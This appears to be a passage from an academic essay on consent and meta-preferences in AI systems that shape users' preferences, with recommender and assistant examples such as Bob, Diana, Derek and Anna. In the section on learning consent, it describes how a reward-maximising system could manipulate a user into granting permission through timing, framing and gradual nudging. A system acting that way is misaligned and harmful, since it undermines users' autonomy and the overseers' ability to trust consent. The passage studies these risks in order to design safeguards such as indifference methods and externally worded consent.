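In the model, a person can rate being shown an article or being nudged, but she cannot separately rate the resulting change in her preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another, and these evaluations would be meta-preferences. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin have argued that recommender systems need meta-preferences too, because users welcome some changes in their tastes and resent others, and their clicks do not show which changes they welcome.

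A person can have a meta-preference without consenting to its being acted on. Derek, for example, might wish he were the sort of man who wrote poetry every morning, but not have given his assistant permission to make him one. A natural way to add consent is to treat it as a limit on what the system may do. Let C be the set of changes that the person has agreed to in advance, described by their direction, size and method. The system then looks for the best policy among those that either leave her development alone or change it only in ways included in C. If C is empty, this is the constrained objective from the table. Each permission she gives adds to C and loosens the limit.

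This distinguishes Bob from Diana without changing their ratings. Bob has permitted nothing, so the system must leave him alone, even if he would be grateful for its influence. If Diana has asked for a nudge on weekday evenings, the trainer may give her one. This approach could also give Derek a real choice, because his assistant would have to tell him that he would probably be unhappy as a poet and ask whether he still wanted its encouragement.

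A person who has given permission should still be able to stop the change at any time, so the system needs permission before the change and no objection during it. If Derek agreed and then hated poetry, a system that enforced his first decision would be holding him to a Ulysses contract while he was fully competent. Being able to stop doesn't solve the problem of Anna's daily pills, because someone who has changed may no longer want to stop. A limit on the size of the change, set beforehand, would protect her even if she didn't want to stop.

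The system also needs an objective to follow within the limit. Suppose Anna agrees to become calmer with her mother, and the system could achieve this in several ways. If it maximized her real-time ratings, it would choose whichever permitted change made her rate it most highly. Consent narrows the question of which of Anna's selves should judge the change but doesn't settle it. Pettigrew's weights for earlier and later selves could settle the rest only if Anna knew what hers were.

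### Why learning consent reopens the loop

A company would be tempted to have the system learn C from feedback, but permission would then be one more preference that the system could change. In the ten-step version of Bob's case, the system would gain 800 points if he said yes. It could ask late at night when he was bored, describe the theories as "news you won't see elsewhere", or begin with very mild articles. Bob might sincerely agree in each case, and after a few weeks of mild articles he might sincerely want to permit more.

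The wording of a question can affect the answer, even when the question is honest. In research that Kanwal and Tran review, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were the same. A system that could test thousands of wordings would soon find the one that got the most people to agree. Asking again every year does not solve this, because a person whose preferences are already locked in may express them again, a point Carroll and colleagues make about retraining.

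*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) suggests a partial remedy. These methods make a system's reward depend on an event without giving the system a motive to change the event's probability. The event could be Bob's answer. If a yes is worth 800 points and a no is worth nothing, the designers could add 800 points whenever he refuses. The system would then score the same either way, so it would gain nothing by pressuring him to agree.

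The compensation has to be accurate. If the designers estimated a yes at 700, a yes would still be worth 100 points more than a refusal. Indifference is also weaker than respect for Bob's decision. The system would have no reason to persuade him, but it would also have no reason to avoid influencing him by accident or to warn him that somebody else was pressing him. The company might still want him to say yes, even if its software did not gain from it.

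It would be safer for someone else to ask Anna for permission before she starts using the system, in wording the system had no part in choosing. The system could read her answer but not change it, so her permission would be like the sealed letter. Her permission would still go out of date, since at 35 she can't foresee everything she will want help with at 50, and by the time she renews it she will have spent years with the system. A break from the daily pills would restore her old outlook, but a break from a chatbot might not, since the changed judgements in the Hong Kong experiment lasted at least two weeks.
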